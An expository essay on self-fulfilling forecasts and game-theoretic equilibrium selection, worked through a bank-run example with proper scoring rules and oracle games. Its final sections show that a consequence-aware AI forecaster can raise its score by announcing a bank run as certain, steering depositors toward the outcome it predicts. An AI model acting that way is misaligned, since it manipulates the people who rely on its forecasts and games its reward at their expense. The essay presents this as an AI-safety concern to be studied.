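# Which game-theoretic selection criteria apply to a lone forecaster's self-consistent forecasts

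## What is a self-consistent forecast, and why can there be several?

A self-consistent forecast is one that is still accurate after its announcement has had its effects. Announcing rain does not affect the weather, but forecasts of elections, prices and bank failures can change the outcome, because voters, traders and depositors act on them. Sometimes several forecasts of the same event would each be accurate if announced, and a forecaster who cares only about accuracy then has no reason to prefer one of them. Game theorists face a similar problem when a game has several equilibria, and they have well-known criteria for choosing among them. But they built those criteria for players with payoffs, and it is not obvious that a single person or machine announcing a probability counts as a player.

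### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the number when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so publishing it changes the chance of a run. Write p for the announced probability and f(p) for the true probability of a run once readers have seen p. In the example,

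f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The rule f is the *reaction function*. It covers everything that happens between the announcement and the event, including how many people read the forecast, how many believe it, and how many of those then queue. A forecast p is self-consistent when f(p) = p, which means p is a *fixed point* of f.

The formula for f(p) is p minus a product, so f(p) = p exactly when one of the product's factors is zero. The first bracket is zero at p = 0.1, the second at 0.6 and the third at 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The same bank on the same day therefore has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper announces 10%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%.

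No other number is a self-consistent forecast. At 0.5, for example, the brackets are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4. Their product is 0.016, and 1.5 times that is 0.024, so f(0.5) = 0.5 − 0.024 = 0.476. A newspaper that announces 50% therefore overstates the danger by 2.4 percentage points.

| Announced p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True f(p) | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.476 | 0.6 | 0.821 | 0.9 | 0.946 |

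To picture this, draw a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, and add the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A forecast is self-consistent wherever the curve of f meets the diagonal. The curve starts on the left edge at 0.081, a little above the diagonal, and drops through it at 0.1. From there it runs underneath until 0.6, where it comes back up through the diagonal, and it stays above until 0.9, where it drops through again and ends at 0.946. Where the curve is above the diagonal, a run is likelier than the newspaper announced; where it is below, less likely. The curve hugs the diagonal throughout, and no forecast in the whole range misses by more than about 8 points. (Oesterheld and colleagues describe f as monotonic. Strictly, it dips by about a hundredth of a percentage point between p = 0 and p = 0.007, and nothing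 hangs on that.)

### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

People doubted that even one correct forecast was possible before they worried about there being three. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would invalidate it.

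*Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes a regress that seemed to prevent forecasters from allowing for the public's reaction. When a forecaster adjusts the forecast for that reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, which is then wrong as well. The bank-run function behaves like this around 0.5. If a newspaper knows that announcing 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, and so announces 47.6% instead, the chance becomes 44.6% and the error grows from 2.4 points to 3.0.

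The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a fictitious bank. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow credited Popper and Donald MacKay with general theorems that no prediction can account for its own effects.

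The best-known answer to these doubts dates from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may drift towards the announced leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who trails (the underdog effect). All three used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map of an interval, solid disc or ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. So if the truth depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the truth it brings about.

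For a single probability, a drawing is enough to show why the theorem holds. The curve of f starts on the left edge of the square at or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at zero and no probability is negative. It ends on the right edge at or below the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at one and no probability exceeds one. Since the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. In the bank example, the gap f(p) − p is 0.081 at the left edge and −0.054 at the right, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

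A self-consistent forecast can exist even if a forecaster who keeps correcting for the public's reaction never reaches it. Suppose the public does the opposite of what it hears, so that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. But 0.5 is self-consistent, and a forecaster who knows f can solve p = 1 − p and announce 0.5 at the first attempt. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that a correct public forecast was possible provided the successive corrections converged. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1965 that this was a tempting mistake about their theorem.

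Knowing f is a lot to ask of a forecaster, though. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know every equation in it, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also raised doubts about existence. He studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

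Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. This seems only half right. A depositor either withdraws or doesn't, but the forecast here is a probability, and the chance of a run can vary smoothly with it as long as different depositors decide to withdraw at different forecasts. The objection holds when everyone reacts at the same forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the published forecast reaches 50%, so that the chance of a run is 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any other. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, and no forecast is self-consistent.

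When no single forecast is self-consistent, a forecaster who randomises can still come close to matching outcomes on average. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 49% and 50%. The average forecast is 49.5%, and a run happens half the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more general result. However abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts, there is an efficient way to find a randomised forecasting rule whose forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and under a collection of statistical tests fixed beforehand. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Perdomo also constructs a case where a rule passes every bounded test of this kind but has a squared error at least as large as that of any rule in the comparison group. In the coin-toss example, a reader who saw "49%" faced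 an 80% chance of a run. The original bank example doesn't require randomisation, because its f is continuous and has exact fixed points. The problem there is that it has more than one.

### Why there can be more than one

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't limit how many there are. A curve that crosses the diagonal from above to below can cross back above it and then below it again, as the bank-run curve does.

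Palacio-Vera's division of people into "hermits" and "trackers" helps explain what sort of public produces a curve like that. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and trackers do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, because the best road is the one that others avoid. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because the last person in the queue loses everything if the others withdraw. In Palacio-Vera's model, a crowd of trackers can make a correct public forecast possible even where a correct private forecast (one the forecaster keeps secret) is not. The announcement gives the trackers something to converge on, though a different announcement might have led them to converge on something else.

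There can be several self-consistent forecasts only if f is steep enough. If 0.1 and 0.6 are both self-consistent, for example, then moving the forecast from 0.1 to 0.6 moves the truth by the same amount, so f has an average slope of exactly 1 between them. If the slope is below 1 in size everywhere, moving the forecast always moves the truth by less, so two different forecasts cannot both be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts over more than two outcomes. In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows that a version of this slope condition makes repeated retraining settle on a single stable model.

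A world with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p is an example. The slope is 0.5, the public responds to the forecast but only half-heartedly, and the one self-consistent forecast is 0.4. For the bank, the slope works out as −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p². This is above 1 for every p between 0.3 and about 0.77, with a peak of 1.245 near p = 0.53. In that middle range each extra point on the forecast adds more than a point to the danger, which is what lets the curve climb back through the diagonal at 0.6. (The condition is sufficient and no more. A curve that falls all the way across the square meets the diagonal exactly once, however steeply it falls, so a public made up of hermits does not cause this particular trouble.)

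According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded in 1954 that a forecaster who understood a social system well enough to forecast it privately faced no further obstacle in principle to forecasting it publicly. That conclusion is fair when there is one fixed point, but it seems too optimistic when there are three, because a newspaper that knows the bank's f perfectly still does not know whether to print 10%, 60% or 90%.

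### Scoring rules

The forecaster's reward may not settle which self-consistent forecast it announces. Forecasters are usually rewarded using a *scoring rule*, which turns the announced probability and the actual outcome into a number, where higher is better. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, for an event the forecast cannot affect, announcing the true probability gives a higher expected score than announcing anything else. Two strictly proper rules are enough for most purposes.

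The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6. A forecaster who announces 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673. One who exaggerates and announces 0.9 has a lower expected score, 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.984. Most of that −0.984 comes from the possibility of a dry day, to which the second forecaster gave only a 10% chance.

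The quadratic score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. For an announcement of 0.6, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the forecaster scores 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if it rains and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52. If the forecaster announces 0.9 instead, the score is 0.98 with rain and −0.62 without, and the expected score at the same chance of rain is 0.34.

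The *honest score*, G(p), is the expected score of announcing p when p is the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, G(0.6) = 0.52. The *accuracy loss* is the expected score a forecaster gives up by announcing p when the true probability is q. Announcing 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 gives an accuracy loss of 0.52 − 0.34 = 0.18. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic accuracy loss is 2(p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

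Strict properness is defined for forecasts that cannot affect the event, because it compares different announcements against one fixed true probability. In the bank example, the true probability changes with the announcement, so the forecaster can no longer use that comparison to decide what to print. We can still calculate how accurate each forecast would be. Announcing 0.5 gives an accuracy loss of 2(0.5 − 0.476)², or about 0.001, while announcing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 gives a loss of exactly zero.

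### How game theorists choose between equilibria

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The stag hunt is the standard example of a game with more than one equilibrium. Two hunters each decide, without consulting each other, whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 no matter what the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

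| First hunter's payoff, second hunter's payoff | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, switching would lower either hunter's payoff from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, switching would lower it from 3 to 0. Both combinations are therefore Nash equilibria. There is also a third, in which each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, but the debate over which equilibrium to select has been about the other two.

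John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) gives two criteria for choosing among equilibria. *Payoff dominance* selects the equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag, where each hunter gets 4 instead of 3. If the hunters could choose an equilibrium together, they would have no apparent reason to choose the other one.

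*Risk dominance* takes into account a hunter's uncertainty about what the partner will do. It selects the equilibrium where the players lose more by mistakenly deviating, measured by the product of their individual losses. A hunter who wrongly leaves the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, and so would the partner, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who wrongly leaves the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3, and so would the partner, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9 and hare is risk dominant. The intuition is that a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only when the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt it too.

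So the two criteria select different equilibria in this game, and game theorists have disagreed about which criterion to use. Harsanyi and Selten considered the payoff-dominant equilibrium the rational choice in the stag hunt. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the relevant criterion.

### The trouble with a lone forecaster

Payoff dominance requires a payoff for each of the bank forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Accuracy is the natural candidate, but all three forecasts are perfectly accurate, so they tie. (Expected score differs slightly from accuracy, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that a scoring rule can still give one accurate forecast a higher expected score than another.) Most depositors would prefer the forecast of 0.1, since a 10% chance of a run is much better for them than a 90% chance. But they don't choose the forecast, and a forecaster rewarded only for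 accuracy gains nothing from protecting their savings.

It is unclear how to even calculate risk dominance here. Its formula multiplies the losses of two players, each of whom might be wrong about what the other will do. But the newspaper publicly announces one number, and f already includes every reader's response to it, so it is unclear whose loss the second factor would be or what the newspaper could be wrong about.

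## In what sense does a lone forecaster play a game?

In an appendix to the paper with the bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues add a second player by defining an *oracle game*. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. One player chooses the forecast p. The other chooses a probability q, which represents what the forecaster's model of the world implies about the event. The first player's payoff is S(p, q), the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q. The second player's payoff is S(q, f(p)), the expected score of q when the true probability is the one that p brings about.

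The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the self-consistent forecasts. Under a strictly proper rule, only the true probability earns the highest expected score. So the first player's only best reply to any q is p = q, and the second player's only best reply to any p is q = f(p). At an equilibrium both equations hold, so p = q = f(p) and p is self-consistent. Conversely, if f(p) = p and the second player chooses q = p, both equations hold, so neither player can gain by switching alone.

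The bank example therefore gives a game with three equilibria: both players choose 0.1, both choose 0.6, or both choose 0.9. If both choose 0.5, the second player gains by switching to f(0.5) = 0.476, and then the first player gains by switching to 0.476 too.

Unlike the stag hunt, the oracle game has no equilibrium in which players randomise. An expected score is linear in the true probability, so a player who faces a random mixture of probabilities has exactly one best choice, the one that best matches their average. Randomising would only lower the player's expected score. The oracle game therefore has no equilibrium at all for the bank whose regulator steps in at 50%, even though a newspaper that tosses a coin to choose its forecast can match outcomes on average.

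### Moving together or moving first

In the oracle game both players choose at the same time, so q stays fixed when the first player considers a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with a version where the first player commits to p and the second player sees p, then answers with q = f(p). The first player can foresee this, so it chooses the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and their usual example is a company that sets its output before its competitors do.

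The order of moves matters even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Take the half-hearted public with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where that forecast is 0.4, and suppose the forecaster considers announcing 0.3 instead. If the true probability q stays at 0.4, the expected quadratic score falls from 0.52 to 0.50. If the forecaster moves first, q falls to 0.35 and the score rises to 0.54. The best forecast for a first mover is 0, which scores 0.6 even though the event then happens one time in five. That forecast is badly wrong, but it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which raises the score more than the error lowers it.

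A forecaster who reasons like the first mover is *consequence-aware*, and one who treats q as fixed is *consequence-blind*. Two of Oesterheld's co-authors introduced these terms in a post signed Rubi and Johannes. They prefer a consequence-blind system because a consequence-aware one has a reason to steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a similar worry that a system scored against what happens can pick whichever self-fulfilling answer gives it the lowest loss.

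Terminology for the two games varies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the score-maximising choice as a Stackelberg equilibrium, while *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the leader's best choice and the follower's answer to it a Nash equilibrium. The survey's label is defensible if the follower's strategy is the whole rule "answer p with f(p)", since a leader who changes p then expects a different answer. But it is wrong if each player's strategy is a single number. At p = 0 and q = 0.2, a leader who could change p while q stayed fixed would move to 0.2. From here on, a Nash equilibrium of the oracle game means an equilibrium of the simultaneous version.

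Rubi and Johannes write that a consequence-blind oracle would have only one valid prediction, because the rest of the world is constant from its perspective. That is true once q is given, but the oracle has to get q from its model of the world, and an accurate model includes the forecast that the newspaper is about to print. They acknowledge that a consequence-blind system with a good world model might model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on, until it outputs some fixed point of the recursion, and that nobody would know in advance which one. So blindness removes the forecaster's incentive to favour 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 over the others, but it doesn't determine which of them the forecaster will announce.

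### Causal and evidential forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues offer an explanation from decision theory for why a forecaster who knows f would treat q as fixed. *Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by what you should expect on learning that you had performed it. The two usually agree, but Newcomb's problem is the standard exception. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because people who do so tend to find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

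According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the oracle game could arise for a forecaster that follows causal decision theory and believes that f(p) is correlated with its forecast without being an effect of it. The score-maximising forecast would correspond to evidential reasoning. (They find the same split in the philosopher Hilary Greaves's work on beliefs that affect their own truth.)

The newspaper's forecast causes withdrawals, because people read it and go to the bank. A causal decision theorist who knows this will take the effect into account and reason like a first mover, so causal decision theory alone doesn't produce the simultaneous game here. Rubi and Johannes seem to recognise this, since they equate consequence-blindness with a "lonely" causal decision theory, in which the forecaster also ignores its influence on other agents. In the bank example, the game is simultaneous almost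 entirely because the forecaster ignores this influence.

A different bank example fits the causal account better. Suppose nobody reads the newspaper, but last night every depositor ran a copy of the AI system that produces its forecast and acted on the answer. The depositors have already decided what to do when the newspaper prints its number, but the number is still excellent evidence about the chance of a run, because the copies gave the same answer. A causal forecaster takes that chance as given and tries to match it, while an evidential forecaster calculates its expected score conditional on announcing each possible number p, which is again S(p, f(p)).

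The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability* links causal reasoning to equilibrium. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once you know that you have made it. For a consequence-blind forecaster, the ratifiable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. Suppose it has settled on 50% for the original bank. Knowing this, it believes that the chance of a run is 47.6%, so 47.6% would be a better announcement and 50% is not ratifiable. If it settles on 10%, it believes that the chance is 10%, so no other announcement would be better and 10% is ratifiable.

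*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. This seems the best sense in which a lone forecaster plays a game. It requires only that the forecaster's belief depend on its choice and that the choice fit the belief, so there need not be an opponent.

Decision theorists also have a selection problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says it is an open problem what a rational agent should do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are. One proposal it covers, by J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, is to compare degrees of ratifiability. With two options, A and B, A's degree of ratifiability is how much better A looks than B, given that one has chosen A.

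For two self-consistent forecasts, the degree of one is the accuracy lost by announcing the other when the first is true. Under the quadratic rule this loss is the same in both directions, so every pair ties. Under the logarithmic rule, 0.6 beats 0.1 by 0.751 to 0.551, and beats 0.9 by 0.311 to 0.226. The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong, so announcing 0.1 or 0.9 when 0.6 is true loses more accuracy than the reverse. The proposal was for problems with two options, so applying it to the bank pair by pair goes beyond its intended use. Still, it is hard to see why changing the scoring rule should turn a three-way tie into a win for 0.6.

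### Who is the second player?

One candidate for the second player is a part of the forecaster itself. In an earlier version of the game, Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the players could be two submodules of the same system, one that makes predictions and one that updates beliefs. They say the two might collapse into a single module, but think it useful to model them separately at first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a similar separation, in which a "Predictor" estimates what would follow from deploying each possible forecast and a separate "Scaffold" chooses among the self-consistent forecasts. The Predictor does the second player's job of working out f(p) and does not choose p.

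If the second player is a world model, its payoff is a modelling device, since nothing good or bad happens to a world model when q is close to f(p). The payoff is there to make q = f(p) the best reply. Treutlein and Hudson use a different payoff, −½(f(p) − q)², and remark that any function with its optimum at q = f(p) would work.

One can also add any quantity that depends only on p. The second player doesn't control p, so the addition can't change which q is best. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) drops a term from a payoff in one of its proofs for this reason, calling it "strategically irrelevant". It is irrelevant to the equilibria, but not to a comparison between them, as the second player's payoffs at the three bank equilibria show (the first row uses the quadratic rule):

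| Second player's payoff function | At 0.1 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(q, f(p)) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| −½(f(p) − q)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½(f(p) − q)² − p | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| −½(f(p) − q)² + p | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

All four games have the same three equilibria, and the forecaster faces the same bank and scoring rule in each. But the second player does best at 0.1 in the third row and at 0.9 in the fourth. Payoff dominance compares every player's payoffs, so its result can depend on which row the modeller chose.

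The loss from a mistake is just as easy to change. Suppose the second player's payoff is −(1 + p)(f(p) − q)². Its best reply is still f(p), but it now loses 1.1 × 0.64 = 0.704 by wrongly switching from 0.1 to 0.9, and 1.9 × 0.64 = 1.216 by wrongly switching from 0.9 to 0.1. If the weight is 2 − p instead of 1 + p, the two losses are swapped. Any criterion that uses the second player's losses therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weight.

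The other candidate is the audience, whose payoffs are real. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues treat a lender and its loan applicants as players in a game where the lender publishes its classification rule and the applicants then adapt. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) also models an agent who has its own utility function and responds to an optimiser's decision. It proves that the Nash equilibria of the game between them coincide with the self-consistent solutions. A modeller is not free to rewrite these payoffs, because they are supposed to describe what somebody wants.

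Depositors play a game in the ordinary sense, but mostly with one another, because each wants to withdraw if enough of the others will. The newspaper's f summarizes how that game turns out after each forecast, but it omits the depositors' payoffs. Two banks could have the same f even if a run would ruin one bank's depositors and only inconvenience the other's, who are insured. An accuracy score treats the two banks alike. A criterion that used the depositors' payoffs could tell them apart, but those payoffs are not the forecaster's.

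### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Some criteria for discarding equilibria depend less on the size of payoffs. In 1975 Selten proposed *trembling-hand perfection*, which tests whether an equilibrium survives if players occasionally slip. In this test, every player has a small probability of choosing at random, so that every option has some chance of occurring. An equilibrium of the original game passes if, for some way of adding slips, equilibria of the game with slips converge to it as the probability of a slip shrinks to zero.

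A small game shows what the test can do:

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Down and Right form an equilibrium, but only because of ties. Against Right, the row player gets 2 from either Up or Down. If the column player occasionally slips to Left, Up becomes strictly better, because against Left it gives the row player 1 and Down gives 0. The column player has the same reason to abandon Right. Up and Left remain an equilibrium if slips are rare enough, because each player strictly loses by switching.

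The oracle game has no ties, because a strictly proper rule gives each player exactly one best reply. With finitely many options, that would be enough for all three bank equilibria to pass. But when forecasts are continuous, slips can move the best replies a little, so the size of that shift is worth calculating.

Suppose each player slips 1% of the time, and a slip lands anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The second player's slips average 0.5, so the first player should aim for p = 0.99q + 0.01 × 0.5. When the first player slips, the true probability is 0.4885 on average, which is the average height of f. The second player should therefore aim for q = 0.99f(p) + 0.01 × 0.4885. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

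p = 0.9801f(p) + 0.0098.

| Chance of a slip | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.113 | 0.611 | 0.876 |
| 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.601 | 0.898 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

All three fixed points survive, including 0.6, because the slope of f is not 1 at any of them. It is 0.4 at the first, 1.225 at the second and 0.64 at the third. The curve therefore crosses the diagonal at each point, and a slight shift of the curve moves the crossing only slightly. If the curve only touched the diagonal at a fixed point, its slope there would be exactly 1, and slips could move the curve off the diagonal altogether.

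The forecast of 0.6 passes Selten's test even though a newspaper that starts at 50% and keeps correcting moves away from it. The test only requires an equilibrium nearby once everyone has allowed for mistakes, not that the players return to it after making one. The stag hunt's randomised equilibrium also passes, because both options have a positive probability there.

Selten's definition has to be adapted for a continuum of forecasts, because no probability distribution can give every number between 0 and 1 a positive chance. Game theorists have adapted it in several ways that don't always agree. One natural approach is to approximate the continuum with a finite grid. If both players may choose only whole percentages under the quadratic rule, the second player picks the percentage nearest to f(p). Rounding then creates new equilibria where f(p) is close to p. For example, a forecast of 61%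 leads to a true chance of 61.2%, which rounds back to 61%. The equilibria are 10%, every whole percentage from 58% to 62%, and 89%, 90% and 91%. Each of the nine has unique best replies, so each passes Selten's test. With a grid of tenths of a percentage point, there are still nine equilibria, all within 0.2 points of 10%, 60% or 90%.

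## Does payoff dominance carry over, or do all honest forecasts score the same?

Payoff dominance can compare the forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, even though all three are perfectly accurate. The expected score depends on how easy the event is to predict as well as on the forecast's accuracy, so forecasts with the same accuracy loss can have different expected scores.

### Why equally accurate forecasts score differently

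The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave a general form for proper scoring rules in 2007, and Oesterheld and colleagues build most of their results on it. For a yes-or-no event, a rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected score can take the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is strictly convex and g(p) is the slope of G at p. Strictly convex means that a straight line between any two points on the curve of G runs above the curve in between.

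For a fixed p, the right-hand side is a straight line in q, tangent to the curve of G at p. A forecaster who announces p when the truth is q gets an expected score equal to the line's height at q, whereas announcing q would give the curve's height there. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangent lines everywhere except where they touch, so the honest forecast has the higher expected score whenever p differs from q. The accuracy loss is the vertical gap between the curve and the line at q.

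At a self-consistent forecast the truth q equals p, so the second term is zero and the expected score is G(p), the honest score. Because G is strictly convex, the honest score varies with p. For the quadratic rule G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², and for the logarithmic rule G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Both are lowest at p = 0.5, where the event is hardest to predict. The honest scores at the bank's three fixed points are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82 under the quadratic rule, and −0.325, −0.673 and −0.325 under the logarithmic rule.

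In the oracle game as Oesterheld and colleagues define it, both players receive G(p) at an equilibrium. Payoff dominance therefore counts against 0.6, which pays both players less than either alternative. It doesn't choose between 0.1 and 0.9, because neither pays more than the other. (A modeller can rewrite the second player's payoffs at will, so from here on the comparison concerns the forecaster's own score.)

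### The middle forecast never wins

No strictly proper scoring rule gives 0.6 the highest honest score among the fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of the others has a higher honest score under any such rule.

The proof is short for the bank. The middle forecast is a weighted average of the outer two, since 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.6. Because G is strictly convex,

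G(0.6) < 0.375 × G(0.1) + 0.625 × G(0.9).

The right-hand side is an average of two scores, so at least one of them must exceed G(0.6). No strictly proper rule can score all three forecasts equally, because the two sides would then be equal, contradicting the inequality. The choice of a strictly proper rule therefore cannot make the forecaster indifferent among the three.

If there are only two self-consistent forecasts, a scoring rule can make them tie, as the quadratic rule does for 0.1 and 0.9. With more than two outcomes, more than two forecasts can tie. Suppose a bank will be rescued, sold or closed, and there are three self-consistent forecasts, each giving a different outcome 80% and the other two 10% each. The quadratic honest score is then 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 for all three. But if a forecast of one third for each outcome is also self-consistent, it scores only 0.33, and no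 strictly proper rule could give it the highest score, because it is the average of the other three.

### Whoever picks the rule picks the winner

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 tie only because they are equally far from 0.5 and both rules treat the two outcomes symmetrically. If the highest fixed point had been 0.85 instead of 0.9, its quadratic score would have been 0.745, which is lower than the score at 0.1, while a fixed point at 0.95 would have scored higher, at 0.905.

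The newspaper can also easily break the tie on purpose. Suppose it pays its forecaster the quadratic score plus a bonus of 0.1 if there is a run. The bonus depends on what happens, not on what the forecaster announced, so the rule is still strictly proper and every accuracy loss is unchanged. But the honest score at p rises by 0.1p, so 0.9 now has the highest honest score. If the newspaper instead deducts 0.1 after a run, 0.1 has the highest.

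Oesterheld and colleagues use a different kind of asymmetric rule, the exponential rule, with G(p) = (2/K)e^(Kp) and K > 0. Its honest score rises as p goes from 0 to 1, so it always favours the highest fixed point. Replacing p with 1 − p gives a rule that always favours the lowest.

| Honest score | At 0.1 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic | −0.325 | −0.673 | −0.325 |
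| Quadratic, plus 0.1 after a run | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Quadratic, minus 0.1 after a run | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Exponential (K = 1) | 2.21 | 3.64 | 4.92 |
| Exponential, mirrored (K = 1) | 4.92 | 2.98 | 2.21 |

All six rules are strictly proper, so they would all elicit the same honest forecast for an event that the forecast cannot affect. Payoff dominance selects a forecast under the last four, but that selection reflects the payment scheme, because the bank, its depositors and the forecaster's knowledge are the same in every row.

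### A forecaster who wants the highest score may not be honest

So far the comparison has covered only self-consistent forecasts, but a consequence-aware forecaster has no reason to stay among them.

The slope g(p) measures what such a forecaster has at stake. It is the difference between the score for announcing p if there is a run and the score if there isn't. Under the quadratic rule g(p) = 4p − 2, so a forecaster who has announced 0.9 scores 1.6 more if there is a run. If it announces 0.91 instead, the true chance of a run rises from 0.9 to about 0.906, which adds about 0.01 to its expected score. The forecast is now slightly wrong, but the forecaster still gains by exaggerating, because the accuracy loss grows with the square of the error and is only about 0.00003.

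The same trade-off applies all the way up. Any expected score equals the honest score for the true probability, minus the accuracy loss. Under the quadratic rule this gives:

| Announced p | True f(p) | Honest score for the truth | Accuracy loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
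| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The newspaper maximises its score by forecasting 1, which announces that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, higher than under any honest forecast. The best low forecast is about 0.03, which scores 0.844. The quadratic rule gives the honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 the same score, but a consequence-aware forecaster scored by it prefers a failing bank to a calm one, because its forecast can bring this particular public closer to a certain run than to certain calm.

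Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster announces about 0.97, and the true chance is about 0.94. The forecaster does not announce 1 because the rule gives a score of minus infinity if an outcome declared impossible happens. The expected score is −0.252, compared with −0.325 for either of the two best honest forecasts.

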